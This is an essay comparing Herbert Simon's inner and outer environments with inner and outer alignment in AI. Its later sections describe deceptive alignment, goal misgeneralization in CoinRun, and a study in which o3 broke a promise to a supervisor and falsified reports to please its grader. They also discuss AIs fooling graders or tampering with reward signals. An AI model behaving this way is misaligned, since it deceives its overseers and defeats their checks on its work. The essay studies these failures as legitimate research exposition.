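# Herbert Simon's inner and outer environments and the distinction between inner and outer alignment

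## What did Herbert Simon mean by an inner and an outer environment?

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996, first published in 1969), Herbert Simon treated any designed thing as the meeting point of an inner environment, its own structure, and an outer environment, the surroundings it works in. Since 2019, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have used the same two words to distinguish outer alignment (giving a system the right training objective) from inner alignment (getting the trained system to pursue that objective). Whether the two distinctions are the same depends first on what Simon meant.

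Simon (1916–2001) spent most of his career at what is now Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and worked across organisation theory, economics, psychology and computer science. His best-known idea is bounded rationality, which holds that people have limited time, information and mental capacity, so unlike the rational agent of classical economics, they cannot weigh every alternative. The biographical chapter *Herbert Simon* recounts that this idea earned him the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics. He also won the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. According to *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, he explained his range of interests to a student by calling himself a monomaniac about decision-making.

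The book began as the Karl Taylor Compton lectures, which Simon gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the spring of 1968. The 1981 edition included a second set of lectures, from Berkeley in 1980, and the 1996 edition added a chapter on complexity. In the preface to the 1981 edition, Simon traced the central problem back to his early research on how organisations run. He had written then that an administrator resembles an actor, whose success depends on the play as well as on the acting. That makes it hard to state facts about administration, as opposed to advice, because a good administrator would behave differently in different circumstances. The same difficulty affects every system people have shaped to a purpose, and the two environments are part of Simon's answer.

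### The artifact as a meeting point

Simon used "artificial" to mean only "man-made", without implying fakery. He wrote that a forest may be natural but a farm is not, and that corn and cattle are products of human ingenuity. Farms, corn and cattle are all subject to natural law, but people have adapted them to human goals, so an account of an artifact has to cover its purpose as well as its physics.

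Serving a purpose involves a relation among three terms: the purpose, the character of the artifact, and the environment in which the artifact performs. Simon's main example is a clock. Its purpose is to tell the time, and its character is an arrangement of gears driven by springs or weights. Whether a clock serves its purpose also depends on where it is. A sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston and of no use in an Arctic winter. A ship's clock has to keep time on a rolling deck accurately enough to fix longitude, so its makers in the eighteenth century had to give it delicate properties that a clock on land does not need. Natural science bears on the clock's construction and the place where it stands, but does not settle what the clock is for.

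From this, Simon defined an artifact as an interface between two environments. The inner environment is what the artifact is made of and how its parts are organised, and the outer environment is the setting in which it has to work. If the two suit each other, the artifact will serve its purpose. Calling a clock's own gears an environment makes more sense if we start from the interface, because natural laws govern what is on both sides of it, with metal and friction on one side and waves and weather on the other.

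A mismatch between the inner and outer environments can be fixed by rebuilding the artifact or by moving it. Simon remarked that a clock that can't withstand buffeting, and so can't serve as a ship's chronometer, can still go on the mantel at home. The distinction also applies to things nobody designed, as long as some process has adapted them to their surroundings. A theory of the airplane has to cover the engine, the atmosphere at different altitudes and the movement of a wing through the air, and a theory of the bird has the same three parts.

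### What the division makes possible

Simon considered this division highly convenient but optional, since a physicist can analyse an airplane or a bird without mentioning purpose. The division's first advantage, he thought, is that an observer can often predict behaviour from the purpose and the outer environment, with very few assumptions about the inner environment.

Many Arctic animals, for example, have white fur, and the usual explanation is that white animals escape detection more easily in snow. Someone who had seen only the snow could predict the colour, knowing little about the animals' biology except that they are often hostile to one another, that they guide themselves by sight, and that natural selection or something like it adapts them. Similarly, economists who know that a firm maximises profit can often predict how it will change its prices after a new sales tax, even if they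 don't know how it makes decisions. Quite different inner environments can therefore achieve the same goal in the same surroundings, as in airplanes and birds, or weight-driven and battery-driven clocks.

These predictions assume that the adapting process produces the best possible result, which it may not. Simon noted that "white is best for snow" becomes an explanation only when someone adds a mechanism, such as natural selection, that would produce the best colour. Later in the book he warned that evolution is short-sighted. It climbs the nearest hill and stops at the top, which in California might be Nob Hill rather than Mount Whitney, the highest peak. An observer who assumed the best possible adaptation would then predict wrongly, and would need to know the system's history to understand it.

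The division also helps someone who starts from the inner environment, because whether an artifact achieves its purpose often depends on only a few features of its surroundings. Biologists call this property homeostasis, the ability of an organism to keep its internal conditions steady while its surroundings vary, and Simon thought most good designs had it. A ship's chronometer, for example, keeps correct time however the ship pitches. Designers can achieve this independence through passive insulation, feedback that corrects errors as they arise, prediction of disturbances, or some combination of these.

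In the best case, a designer could describe the interface alone and leave out most of the detail of the inner and outer environments. Simon's example is a device that counts to one thousand. It needs at least a thousand distinct states, the ability to stay in any of them, and a way of moving from each to the next. A wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc would work because it has 1,080 positions, as would ten on-off switches, which have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. With a suitable converter between outside and inside pulses, either device could count anything.

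### The motor controller

Simon's fuller example was a June 1919 patent for a device that controls an electric motor. The patent claims hardly mention concrete parts. They refer instead to "reversing means" and "field-weakening means". Weakening the magnetic field of such a motor raises its speed but reduces its turning force. The claims specify that the reversing means keep the field-weakening means out of action while the motor starts, then let them act to different degrees. A separate passage gives the purpose, listing high turning force at the start and quick reversals among the advantages. The patent doesn't specify how to build a reversing means. Simon supposed that any engineering undergraduate could design a purely mechanical system with the same behaviour.

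The inventor then used the motor in a planing machine, whose bed slides back and forth. Two lugs project from the bed. As the bed nears the end of its travel, one lug pushes a lever, which turns the controller's main shaft, and the controller reverses the motor. The bed then travels the other way until the second lug pushes the lever back, and the cycle repeats.

The motor's timing thus depends on the distance between the lugs. If an operator moves them further apart, the motor runs longer in each direction before it reverses. The lugs belong to the outer environment, so the outer environment shapes the motor's behaviour. Simon argued that this is generally true of well-designed systems, and that to predict what such a system will do, we need only ask how a rationally designed system would behave in the same circumstances.

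### The limits of adaptation

A design needs more than an objective. Simon gave the example of "means for scratching diamonds", which states an objective but isn't a design until somebody finds a real material hard enough to do it. Often the best available material or mechanism meets the objective only approximately, and then the properties of the inner environment "show through" in the system's behaviour.

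The motor controller is meant partly to reverse the motor quickly, but a motor has to obey electromagnetic and mechanical laws, and a task could easily call for a quicker reversal than it can manage. An observer learns only what the motor has been asked to do until the demands become severe enough to reveal something about how it works inside. Similarly, a bridge in ordinary use behaves simply as a fairly smooth, level surface for vehicles, and only an overload reveals the physical properties of its materials.

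Good performance in easy conditions is weak evidence of what an artifact is like inside, because many different inner environments would produce it. Two clocks that keep equally good time on a mantel may behave very differently at sea. Even failure gives only partial information, since it mainly exposes the features that limit performance. For Simon, these limits also answered the problem he had met in his research on administration. A perfectly adaptable system would reflect only its circumstances, but real systems adapt imperfectly, so there are facts about them to discover.

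The digital computer came closest to the perfectly adaptable case. Simon observed that, apart from its speed, almost nothing in a working computer's behaviour reveals what its components are made of. Yet that behaviour can still be hard to predict. When engineers built the first time-sharing systems, which let many users work on one machine, most of the designs had serious deficiencies and most forecasts of their performance were badly wrong. The engineers had to build the systems and watch them run to find out how they would perform.

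The boundary between the two environments is also less fixed than in the clock example. In his chapter on economics, Simon drew it at the skin of the entrepreneur, so that the firm's own factory counts as part of the outer environment. He also placed goals differently in different chapters. In the first chapter, purpose is a separate term that links the two environments. In the economics chapter, the goal of maximising profit defines the firm's inner environment, and in the chapter on psychology, people's goals define the interface. These placements are hard to reconcile, so anyone applying the scheme has to say which one they mean.

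### The ant on the beach

The best-known passage in the book opens the chapter on psychology. An ant crosses a beach towards its home, going up a steep slope and around a pebble. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon suggested that the complexity lies in the surface of the beach. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes. Another small creature with the same home might follow much the same path, and so might a robot with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter had already built an electromechanical "turtle" that explored a room and returned to its nest to recharge. In 1956, Simon had noted the likeness between such machines and his own account of rationality, as the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski recalls in *Models of Environment* (2016).

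Simon hypothesised that an ant is quite simple as a behaving system, and that the apparent complexity of its behaviour largely reflects the complexity of its environment. He then proposed the same of human beings, though he discussed only thinking, while believing the hypothesis true of the whole person. He also counted the information in a person's memory as part of the outer environment. This left a small set of fixed limits on thought as the inner environment, such as a short-term memory that holds about seven familiar units.

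Simon relied on evidence from laboratory tasks, including chess experiments by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot and others. The experimenters showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and then asked them to reconstruct it. Masters placed the 20 or more pieces almost without error, while weak players placed hardly any correctly. When the experimenters arranged the same number of pieces at random, the masters did only slightly better than the weak players. Simon concluded that masters have learned a great many patterns, but have no special gift of visual imagery and work within the same narrow limits as everyone else.

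Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked the step from ant to human in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, an essay in the magazine *Partisan Review* (Weizenbaum, 1975). He pointed out that Simon had first called the microscopic details of an ant's inner environment irrelevant to its behaviour. He objected that Simon then extended this claim to the inner environment of "the whole man" by swapping one word. He also argued that the evidence could never count against the hypothesis. A fair test might look at people who are grieving or having a religious experience. Weizenbaum compared psychologists, who study puzzles because puzzles suit their methods, to the drunkard who looks for his lost keys under the lamppost because the light is better there.

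The charge of irrelevance goes too far. Simon called the inner environment simple, but his account of adaptation depends on the ways in which it shows through. Weizenbaum also quoted Simon's belief about the whole man without its qualification, which appears in the 1981 text of *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter that Simon said he had barely changed since 1969. The complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss. In a footnote to the same passage, Simon concedes that emotion and motivation would seem to require more physiological detail than the book's thinking tasks do, which is close to Weizenbaum's point about grief. Simon's treatment of memory raises a further difficulty, because if everything a person has learned belongs to the outer environment, the inner environment becomes simple partly by definition.

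In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), the AI researchers Philip Agre and Ian Horswill objected to the blurring of the line between agent and world. They were criticizing the theory of problem solving that Simon developed with Allen Newell, not his passage about the ant. In that theory, the "task environment" is the formal structure of the choices open to the solver and their outcomes. It depends on what the solver can perceive and do, so two agents with different senses or abilities would have different task environments even in the same room and with the same goal. This causes no trouble in chess or theorem-proving, where a solver can simulate the whole domain in the head. It matters a great deal in physical activity, where actions have uncertain results and the solver needs to know whether a step takes place in the mind or in the world. Agre and Horswill kept the idea of describing surroundings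 in terms of what makes a difference to the agent. But this idea creates a problem for Simon's method of prediction, because an observer who describes the outer environment this way has already used facts about the inner environment.

Miłkowski (2017), in *Situatedness and Embodiment of Computational Systems*, defended Simon against a different group of critics, who hold that thinking depends on the body and on constant interaction with the world. One of them, the philosopher John Haugeland, took Simon to mean that people will be easier to understand than we thought, because so much of the complexity in their behaviour comes from outside them. Miłkowski called this "a huge simplification" and answered it with Newell and Simon's experiments, in which people solved puzzles where each letter stands for a digit, such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. People solved the same puzzle in substantially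 different ways, so the puzzle cannot explain the differences. Solvers without mathematical training tried digits one by one, while others saw that a digit's position determines its value and could set up an equation.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Simon explained behaviour by the surroundings alone. It also counts against Weizenbaum's first objection, although Miłkowski does not discuss Weizenbaum. It does less to settle where the inner environment ends, because the solvers differed mainly in what they had learned, and Simon had assigned learned information to the outer environment. Miłkowski quotes Simon's admission that there is "a certain arbitrariness in drawing the boundary". Miłkowski recommends including whatever factors make a difference to the behaviour in question, and thinks that saying which environment they belong to adds little to the explanation.

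## What do inner and outer alignment mean in AI?

A clockmaker chooses every gear, but the developers of a modern AI model leave most such choices to a training procedure. They set up a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values called parameters. The training procedure then searches for values that make the network perform well. Outer and inner alignment concern two points where this search can produce something the developers did not want.

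### What training settles and what it leaves open

The procedure needs a measure of performance, called the training objective. This may be a loss, which rises with the model's errors. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions, it is usually a reward. At each step the procedure runs the model on some training cases, scores the results and estimates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the score. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score. For a loss L and parameters θ, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. This method is called gradient descent.

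Training favours parameters that produce high-scoring behaviour on the training cases, but it does not write the training objective into the model. Different parameters can produce the same behaviour for different reasons. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent learning to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward does not favour either. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the first agent would head for a door and the second for a red object.

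### The chain from purpose to behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues gave the two terms their standard definitions. Their scheme amounts to a chain with four steps, which the maze illustrates.

| Step | Original term | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The programmers' intended goal | An agent that finds doors |
| Training objective | Base objective | 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise |
| Learned objective | Mesa-objective | Reach doors, or reach red things |
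| Behaviour | Behavioral objective (what the behaviour appears to aim at) | Goes to the door, as long as doors are red |

Outer alignment is agreement between the purpose and the training objective. Inner alignment is agreement between the training objective and the learned objective. Hubinger and colleagues chose the words "inner" and "outer" because inner alignment concerns a gap entirely within the machine learning system, while outer alignment concerns a gap between the system and the people outside it. The training objective therefore counts as part of the system. None of the 35 works in their reference list is by Simon.

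Hubinger and colleagues also use "purpose" to mean what training selects a system to do, and "goal" to mean what the system itself pursues. Something can have a purpose without having a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Most image classifiers, like the bottle cap, do not search in this way. But training might produce a network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best, which they call a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being a proposed opposite of "meta"). In its original sense, inner alignment is a problem only for mesa-optimizers, so developers would not have to solve it if they could prevent mesa-optimizers from arising.

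Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a failure of inner alignment with an analogy in which evolution is the training procedure and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. Plants get by on responses that selection has built into them, whereas humans make plans and choose among them. Few people care how common their genes are in the population, and someone who decides not to have children may be pursuing their own aims very well while doing badly by the standard of natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. It does show that selection for one thing can produce a planner that wants another, but not how often gradient descent would do the same.

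"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) is most concerned with deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer might understand the training objective and score highly on it only to protect a different objective that it will pursue later. Its behaviour in training would then look the same as that of a model with the right objective. The paper acknowledges that all this was speculative at the time.

### The coin at the end of the level

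*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the first experimental demonstrations of a related failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. The best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes.

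In training, the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. It still dodged the hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The success rate alone can hide this, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference.

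Both "move right" and "go to the wall" would explain the agent's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell them apart. The agent went through it in all 114 cases. But the agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that predicted future reward, and they had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

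Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins in any position.

In CoinRun, outer alignment succeeded but inner alignment failed. The designers wanted the agent to collect coins and rewarded it for doing so, but it still learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that the score helps to distinguish this failure from a faulty training objective, because a model that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, while an agent that misses the coin scores poorly.

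In other cases the right goal is less clear. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested them with a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, though nothing in training had settled whether colour or shape mattered.

None of this shows a learned objective in the strict sense. Langosco and colleagues inferred the goals from behaviour and said their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. A network that had only learned to keep moving right and jump over hazards would have behaved in much the same way.

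### A language model and its grader

In July 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's commercial language model o3. The model was trained heavily by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the paper calls reward-seeking. As with the red doors, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model while the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

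Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, according to which the grader rewards one style of Python code while users prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f).

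A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. In other versions of the comparison, the researchers replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. They instilled the beliefs through training because a model that reads them in a prompt may disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested.

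They applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The longer paper on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), adds that the rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

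Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then faced a coding task that it could complete only by using it. When a late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When those beliefs were reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

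To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and tried to identify that party. They mostly succeeded, though the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The o3 results are good evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, at least in these settings. They do not show whether it valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The definition of reward-seeking is meant to cover both cases.

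Reward-seeking may also be harder to fix than the CoinRun failure. Moving the coin in training worked because an agent that just ran to the right then earned less reward. A reward-seeker that correctly judges what its grader will reward loses no reward in any training case, so adding more varied cases may not help.

Whether a reward-seeker is a failure of outer or inner alignment depends on what the training objective is. If the objective is a high score from the grader, a reward-seeker pursues it faithfully, and any fault is in what the grader rewards (outer alignment). If the objective is the rewarded behaviour, such as honest work, a model that pursues the reward itself has learned the wrong objective (inner alignment).

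### How usage varies

This ambiguity is common in the literature. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who said in an interview that people generally cannot look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another inner alignment. Christiano mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan, in which developers first find an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that adopts it. He concedes that "objective" has two meanings in this plan, because the first objective ranks systems or their behaviour while the second is something a system pursues.

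Hubinger's usage has changed too. He later defined outer alignment as finding a loss or reward such that a model optimizing for it would be desirable. In private correspondence with Turner, he gave a looser version: if the reward is for collecting gold coins, the agent should care about gold coins rather than reward.

Some researchers use the terms for systems with a built-in reward signal and a part that learns to predict it, much like CoinRun's critic. Outer alignment then depends on whether the reward fits the designers' purpose, and inner alignment on whether the predictions match the reward. This use doesn't require a mesa-optimizer to emerge unplanned. But if a system correctly learned that tampering with its reward signal would increase its reward, its inner alignment would improve even though its designers would be worse off.

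Others drop the requirement of internal search. Quintin Pope, a collaborator of Turner's, called the language model GPT-3 "not inner aligned" to its training objective of predicting text, because a suitable prompt can make it act in ways that increase its prediction errors. Langosco and colleagues avoided the term but proposed a test based only on behaviour. They compare how probable a path through an environment is for an agent pursuing some reward and for a "device" following a fixed policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the path is more probable for the agent and the intended reward is low. The test correctly distinguished an agent heading for the wrong square in a small grid world from one that had got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable for large environments.

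In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues derive a similar-looking distinction from the theory of incentives. They say that a loss function achieves external alignment if the resulting system, including the rule that turns its predictions into decisions, maximises the human's expected utility. It achieves internal alignment if the resulting model does as well as possible by that loss function.

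Autor and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, supposing that a missed case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They compared a model trained with that ratio in its loss, which is the obvious approach, with one trained without it, whose predictions they adjusted afterwards. The second model had a 7% lower loss, even by the weighted measure that the first was trained to minimize. They explain that under heavy weighting, a model can lower its loss by predicting pneumonia almost regardless of the image, so it has less incentive to learn what pneumonia looks like. The internal problem they describe is therefore that the classifier learns too little. It has no rival goal, so the resemblance to Hubinger's inner alignment is partly a matter of shared wording.

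### Turner's objection

In his essay, Turner argues against using the split between inner and outer alignment as a plan for building safe systems. Under that plan, developers write an objective that captures what they want, train a model on it, and get the model to care about that objective alone. Turner thinks each step is either needlessly hard or unnecessary.

Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds, and they train it to seek high marks from a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If inner alignment succeeds, the AI's goal is to get high marks. It would then have reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any grader of real-world tasks. The developers would have built an AI that works against its grader, so they would need a grader that no such AI could fool.

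Turner instead proposes treating the loss as a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like it. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that is not the final goal. On this view, a sequence of rewards matters for the behaviour and values it produces.

Turner adds that human values did not arise through inner alignment. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising the output of his brain's reward circuitry. By that standard, the only process known to produce human values is an inner alignment failure. Turner treats this as modest evidence, about one bit, which would double the odds in favour of his view.

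Hubinger has conceded part of the case, calling it "our biggest mistake" to presume that an aligned model must optimize an aligned loss function. Turner objects less to the gold-coin version, which does not require a grader that can withstand attack. According to Turner's write-up of their exchange, which Hubinger accepted as a fair account of his position, Hubinger answered that developers would in practice still need enough reward data to rule out silver coins and perhaps to discourage deception.

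The author of the best reply in the comments agrees with Turner that grading of this kind is extremely hard and that a loss function shapes a network without directly determining its aims, but disputes his optimism. The commenter argues that developers therefore have even less control over the system they end up with, which makes alignment harder. This does not refute Turner's criticism of the two-step plan, but it does show a gap in his alternative, because developers who stop asking a model to pursue its training objective need some other way to know what it will pursue. Turner accepts that alignment remains difficult, and regards predicting how rewards turn into values as the central unsolved problem.

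## Do Simon's two environments match the two alignment problems?

Turner's unsolved problem is how to predict what a trained model will pursue. Simon's account of artifacts raises a similar problem, because an observer learns little about an artifact's inside from its good performance in easy conditions. Despite this likeness and the shared words "inner" and "outer", no published work seems to argue in any detail that the two distinctions are the same, so the comparison has to start from the definitions.

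| | Simon | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Outer" | Outer environment: the surroundings in which the artifact operates | Outer alignment: agreement between the purpose and the training objective |
| "Inner" | Inner environment: the substance and organisation of the artifact | Inner alignment: agreement between the training objective and the learned objective |
| What the words name | Two parts of the world | Two relations between goals |
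| What success requires | The two environments suit each other, given the purpose | Both agreements hold, and the model is capable enough |

Simon's scheme also includes a relation, the fit between an artifact and its surroundings, but the only term it shares with the alignment scheme is purpose.

### What the two schemes have in common

Success depends on fit in both cases. Nobody can call a clock good without knowing where it will be used, or call a learned objective misaligned without knowing which objective it was supposed to match. An agent that heads for red things would be aligned if its developers had wanted and rewarded finding red things.

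Both schemes also treat a change of surroundings as a way to find out what is inside. Simon connected this with imitation. An artificial object, he wrote, resembles the real one from without and not from within. His example is a damped spring and a damped electrical circuit. Both obey an equation of the form

a·y″ + b·y′ + c·y = 0,

where y is the displacement of the spring or the charge in the circuit. Engineers can use either to imitate the other, and someone who saw only the readings could not tell which was which. But a spring that someone stretches too far stops obeying the equation, and then the difference appears.

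A maze agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things also behave alike until the doors are painted blue. Overloading a bridge and moving the coin in a CoinRun level both test an artifact outside its usual range, and they reveal differences in inner structure that ordinary use cannot. This resemblance is real, but it concerns how people get evidence about an artifact and does not make an environment the same thing as an alignment problem.

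### Surroundings and objectives

Machine learning already has a term for what Simon called the outer environment. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, use "environment" and "domain" interchangeably for the setting that data come from. If X is the input to a model and Y the correct answer, distribution shift means that

P(X, Y | E = e<sub>s</sub>) ≠ P(X, Y | E = e<sub>t</sub>),

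where e<sub>s</sub> is the environment of the training data and e<sub>t</sub> the one the model meets later. A model with a low average loss in e<sub>s</sub> may do much worse in e<sub>t</sub>.

Outer alignment concerns the choice of reward, and a badly chosen reward is wrong from the first day of training, even if the outer environment never changes. Distribution shift, which is a change in the outer environment, typically reveals a failure of inner alignment. Someone who matched Simon's terms to the alignment terms by the words "inner" and "outer" would therefore wrongly classify the moved coin as an outer alignment problem.

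The two uses of "inner" are closer. If a model has a learned objective, it is somewhere in the trained network, and so in the inner environment. But the inner environment also includes the model's skills, its stored information and everything else about how it works. Inner alignment is a match between the learned objective and the training objective, which need not be in the finished model. Hubinger and colleagues drew their boundary around both the model and the training setup that produced it, whereas Simon usually drew his around just the finished artifact.

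A commenter on an online forum ran into this gap while trying to restate familiar ideas about AI risk using a definition of optimization that refers only to a system and its surroundings. On this definition, a system optimizes if it reliably moves towards some set of target states, even after disturbances. With some adjustment, the commenter could restate inner alignment as the requirement that adding the AI to a setting that contains its user produces a combined system that reliably does what the user wants. The commenter put only question marks next to outer alignment. The definition describes observed behaviour and does not include a separately written objective.

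The commenter took this as a sign that outer alignment matters less as a concept. It could equally mean that the definition omits a problem developers face, since they write training objectives and do get them wrong. The restatement also changes the meaning of inner alignment. It compares the AI's effects directly with the user's wishes and leaves out the training objective, so the two problems become one. Simon's test of whether an artifact serves its purpose in its surroundings merges them in the same way.

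### The diet problem

Simon gave a more formal version of his scheme in chapter 5, on design. A designer controls some quantities, which he called command variables, and has to take others as given. The command variables represent the inner environment, because they specify the alternatives open to the designer. The given quantities represent the outer environment. A utility function scores each combination, and constraints rule some combinations out. With x for the command variables, e for the given quantities and U for the utility function, the designer has to

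choose x to maximise U(x, e), subject to the constraints.

He illustrates this with the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest foods that meet certain nutritional requirements. Here x is the quantity of each food, e is the prices and nutritional contents, and U is the negative of the cost, so the cheapest diet scores highest.

In an invented example, a person needs 70 g of protein a day. Beans cost 2 per kilogram and contain 200 g of protein per kilogram, while milk costs 1 per litre and contains 35 g per litre. Meeting the need takes 0.35 kg of beans, which costs 0.70, or 2 litres of milk, which costs 2.00, so beans are the cheaper choice. If the price of beans rises above about 5.71 per kilogram, milk becomes cheaper. At 6 per kilogram, for instance, the beans cost 2.10. The purpose and the foods are the same. Only e has changed, and the best x has changed with it, which is what Simon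 meant by adaptation to an outer environment.

Suppose the person setting up the problem forgot about calcium. The daily requirement is 1,000 mg, and a kilogram of beans contains 1,000 mg and a litre of milk 1,200 mg. With beans at 2, the all-bean diet solves the problem as written but supplies only 350 mg. With the calcium requirement added, the cheapest diet is about 240 g of beans and 0.63 litres of milk, which costs about 1.11. The omission is a failure of outer alignment, because the stated problem does not match the purpose. The surroundings did not change, and a better solver would have found the same inadequate diet.

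Inner alignment can fail only if there is a buyer. Suppose someone trains a buyer during months when the price of beans stays between 2 and 5, praising each purchase that supplies the protein at the lowest cost. The buyer might learn to look for the cheapest protein or just to buy beans, and would earn the same praise either way. When the price reaches 6, a buyer who learned to buy beans still buys them and pays 2.10 instead of 2.00.

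Simon's formula has no place for this second failure. In the formula x is a quantity of food, and foods have no goals. To represent the buyer, we need one maximisation inside another:

- training chooses θ to maximise U over the situations that come up in training;
- the trained buyer then chooses x to maximise W<sub>θ</sub>(x, e).

Here θ stands for whatever training can change in the buyer, and W<sub>θ</sub> is the learned objective. Inner alignment holds if W<sub>θ</sub> and U rank the same choices highest, including at values of e that did not occur in training. Outer alignment depends on whether U was the right thing to maximise. A designer who uses only the original formula chooses x directly, so there is no W<sub>θ</sub>.

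### Failures of capacity and rival goals

Many failures fit Simon's scheme, but they are failures of capacity, such as a motor that reverses too slowly or a bridge that gives way. In chapter 2, on economics, he drew a related distinction between choosing the right action for the circumstances (substantive rationality) and being able to work out what that action is (procedural rationality).

The textbook firm needs only substantive rationality. It has a cost curve and a revenue curve, and elementary calculus gives the output at which profit is highest. Real firms can only guess how much they will sell at each price, and they also have to choose products, schedule factories and weigh risks. They therefore look for an alternative that meets their aspirations, and if they find none, their aspirations gradually fall. Simon called this satisficing. A firm that satisfices may earn much less than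 it could have, but it is still pursuing its owners' aims.

The CoinRun agent failed differently, because it kept its skill at dodging hazards and used it to get to the wrong place. One way to separate the two kinds of failure is to ask what greater ability would do, since it reduces failures of capacity but can make a rival goal more harmful. A buyer who overpays because of poor arithmetic would do better with a calculator. A buyer set on beans would use the calculator to find the cheapest beans, and would try another shop if the first had sold out. The sold-out shop is also a test of whether the buyer has a goal at all, since a buyer with only a habit of picking up beans at one counter might go home with nothing.

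Liu and colleagues mostly discuss distribution shift as a loss of performance. In one of their examples, an image classifier trained on photographs of chairs and bikes becomes less accurate when it has to recognise them in paintings. Their category of spurious correlation, which covers non-causal associations in the training data that change in the test data, is closer to the alignment case. The association between the coin and the right-hand end of the level was one of these. But a classifier can rely on such an association and give wrong answers without pursuing a goal. The same flaw in the training data can therefore lead to wrong answers or to the pursuit of a wrong goal, depending on the kind of system trained on it.

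### Goals in the inner environment

Simon came much nearer to inner alignment in the economics chapter, where he put goals in the inner environment alongside "capabilities for rational, adaptive behavior". A wrong goal then belongs to the inner environment, just as a lack of skill does. But for most of the chapter he took the goal as given and asked how limited knowledge and computing power affect how it is pursued.

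Simon also discussed how firms get employees, who have aims of their own, to work for the firm's goals. New institutional economists such as Oliver Williamson assumed that employees act from self-interest, so firms have to reward them for following the organisation's goals and supervise them to make sure they do. Simon thought this left out loyalty, which he preferred to call identification. Employees who identify with a group adopt its goals as their own and see the world through the information and assumptions around them at work. He argued that no organisation could survive if it got only the work that employees found selfishly rewarding and that supervisors could enforce.

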